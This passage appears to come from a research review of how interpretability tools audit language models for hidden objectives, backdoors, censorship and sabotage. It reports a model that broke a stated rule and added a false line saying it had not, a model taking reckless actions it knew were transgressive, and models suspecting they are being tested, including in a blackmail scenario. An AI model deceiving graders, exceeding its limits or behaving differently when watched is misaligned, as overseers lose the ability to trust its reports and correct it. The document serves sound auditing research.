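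Only the OLMo findings have this confirmation, because the other two developers have not published their data. The two results also measure different abilities. Flagging an input as it arrives is closer to monitoring than to auditing. The backdoor score does not show how reliably a person could work out a developer's priorities from a list of directions.

### Audits before release

Anthropic has tested natural language autoencoders on a planted objective and has also used them to explain an unplanned fault. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first describes an activation **h** in ordinary text, and the second tries to rebuild **h** from the description. Training minimises ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖², where **ĥ** is the rebuilt activation. This rewards descriptions that carry information about the activation, but does not directly require them to be true. *Natural Language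 Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that the descriptions often contain false details about the text the model had read.

The planted test used the chatbot from the original hidden-objective game. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an auditing agent with the tool identified the objective in 12 to 15 per cent of runs, without access to the chatbot's training data. Without the tool, the agent succeeded in less than 3 per cent of runs, even with other interpretability tools. The result depended on which layer the researchers applied the tool to. At a later layer, its descriptions mentioned individual biases but not the idea of exploiting reward models.

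The unplanned fault appeared in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations, each of which switched to a different language. The descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model used it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. In one case, they mentioned Russian before the user had written anything that hinted at it.

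This suggested to the researchers that the model had learned from faulty training examples to guess the user's "real" language. In these examples, the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. The researchers later found such examples in the training data. In another case, the model kept answering 48 although its own calculations gave 24, and the tool helped them trace this fault to its training data too.

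The language case is the clearest evidence that a tool tested on a planted behaviour can help with an ordinary one, because the training data confirmed a specific prediction. But the researchers already knew about the fault, so the tool helped explain it rather than detect it. The paper presents these as case studies and gives no success rate for such explanations.

Most white-box findings in audits before release have no such confirmation. For example, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 documents the model's reckless actions, but it infers from interpretability analyses that the model knows they are transgressive while it takes them.

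The same problem arises with cheating during training. In one case, an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, was told not to use macros in a program, but it used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. The natural language autoencoder produced descriptions of a trick to mislead a grader. Anyone who read the program could see that the model had broken the rule, so the autoencoder added only the motive, which nobody could check.

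Anthropic has also tested its pre-release audit as a whole, using a lightweight version in the game with three models trained to sabotage the company. This game is a positive control for the audit, but only for open sabotage.

### When there is no clean reference model

Model diffing needs a reference model, and an ordinary model may have no earlier version that is known to lack the behaviour. The previous release is the obvious substitute, but if two successive Qwen models, for example, censor the same subjects to the same degree, comparing them will not reveal the censorship. The base model is a cleaner reference, but the comparison then includes everything the model learned in becoming an assistant. Developers have more options than outsiders because they keep copies of a model from different stages of training. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, for example, includes an analysis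 of how the model's internal representations changed during training.

Zhong and Raghunathan also applied their method to the fine-tuned weights alone, without a reference model. Detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. An auditor would not know in advance which kind of model they were examining.

Another option is to compare models from different developers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) uses a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but learns one dictionary for two models. A standard crosscoder favours features that the two models share, so Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for features of each model alone. They tested this on synthetic activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two simulated models. The new version found more of those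 102 than a standard crosscoder, but usually also had more false positives.

Researchers who compared Qwen3-8B with a Llama model found a feature in Qwen associated with the Chinese government's positions. Suppressing it made the model more truthful about Tiananmen Square, which fits what was already known about Qwen's censorship. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers found an unexpected feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

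The censorship feature appeared in all five crosscoders trained on this pair, and a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in four. But most of the features that seemed exclusive to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to find leads that researchers then check in other ways.

### When nobody can set the strength

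Researchers can't choose the strength of a behaviour they don't know about. The natural cases also tend to be strong. Journalists and users had noticed Chinese censorship long before anyone used it to test tools, and Opus 4.6's language switching was obvious to anyone who read the answers. If detection does rise with strength, results from these cases overstate how well the tools would find a weaker behaviour.

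Once researchers know about a natural behaviour, they can sometimes vary its strength. The censored models answer some questions falsely more often than others, so researchers could group the questions by that rate and compare the methods on each group. Casademunt and colleagues did not do this. They deliberately chose questions that the models usually answered falsely but sometimes answered truthfully. They expected that removing the activation direction associated with refusal would easily have been the best method on questions the models always refuse. The ranking of methods may therefore depend on how completely a model suppresses an answer and whether it lies or refuses.

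Retraining offers more control. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, preference training unintentionally led a version of OLMo 2 7B to comply with some harmful requests. The researchers used probes to identify the training examples responsible, and the behaviour became much weaker when they removed those examples and retrained the model. Removing a quarter, half or all of the examples could produce a series of models in which a naturally occurring behaviour varies in strength. Few outsiders could do this, because it requires the training data and enough computing power to repeat the training.

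The closest thing to a dose-response test on an ordinary model is a measurement of how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the natural language autoencoder to 50 tokens from each response and counted a response as showing suspicion if any of the resulting descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, Anthropic found suspicion in 26 per cent of responses on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations.

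Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect it. When they rewrote prompts from 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests, measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in all of them. They also tested a steering vector for being tested on six evaluations. Adding the vector raised measured suspicion on all six, and subtracting it lowered suspicion. In a separate series with several strengths of subtraction, suspicion was already close to zero on six of nine evaluations. On the other three, it fell steadily as the researchers subtracted more.

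That is the pattern a dose-response argument predicts, where the dose is a change to the internal signal. It shows that the tool responds to a signal the researchers control, but not how often it would detect suspicion that arose on its own. One result suggests that it misses some. In a test where the model has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model said outright that it suspected a test in more responses than the tool flagged for suspicion. The 50 tokens came from responses thousands of tokens long, and even the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's statement did not mention a test.
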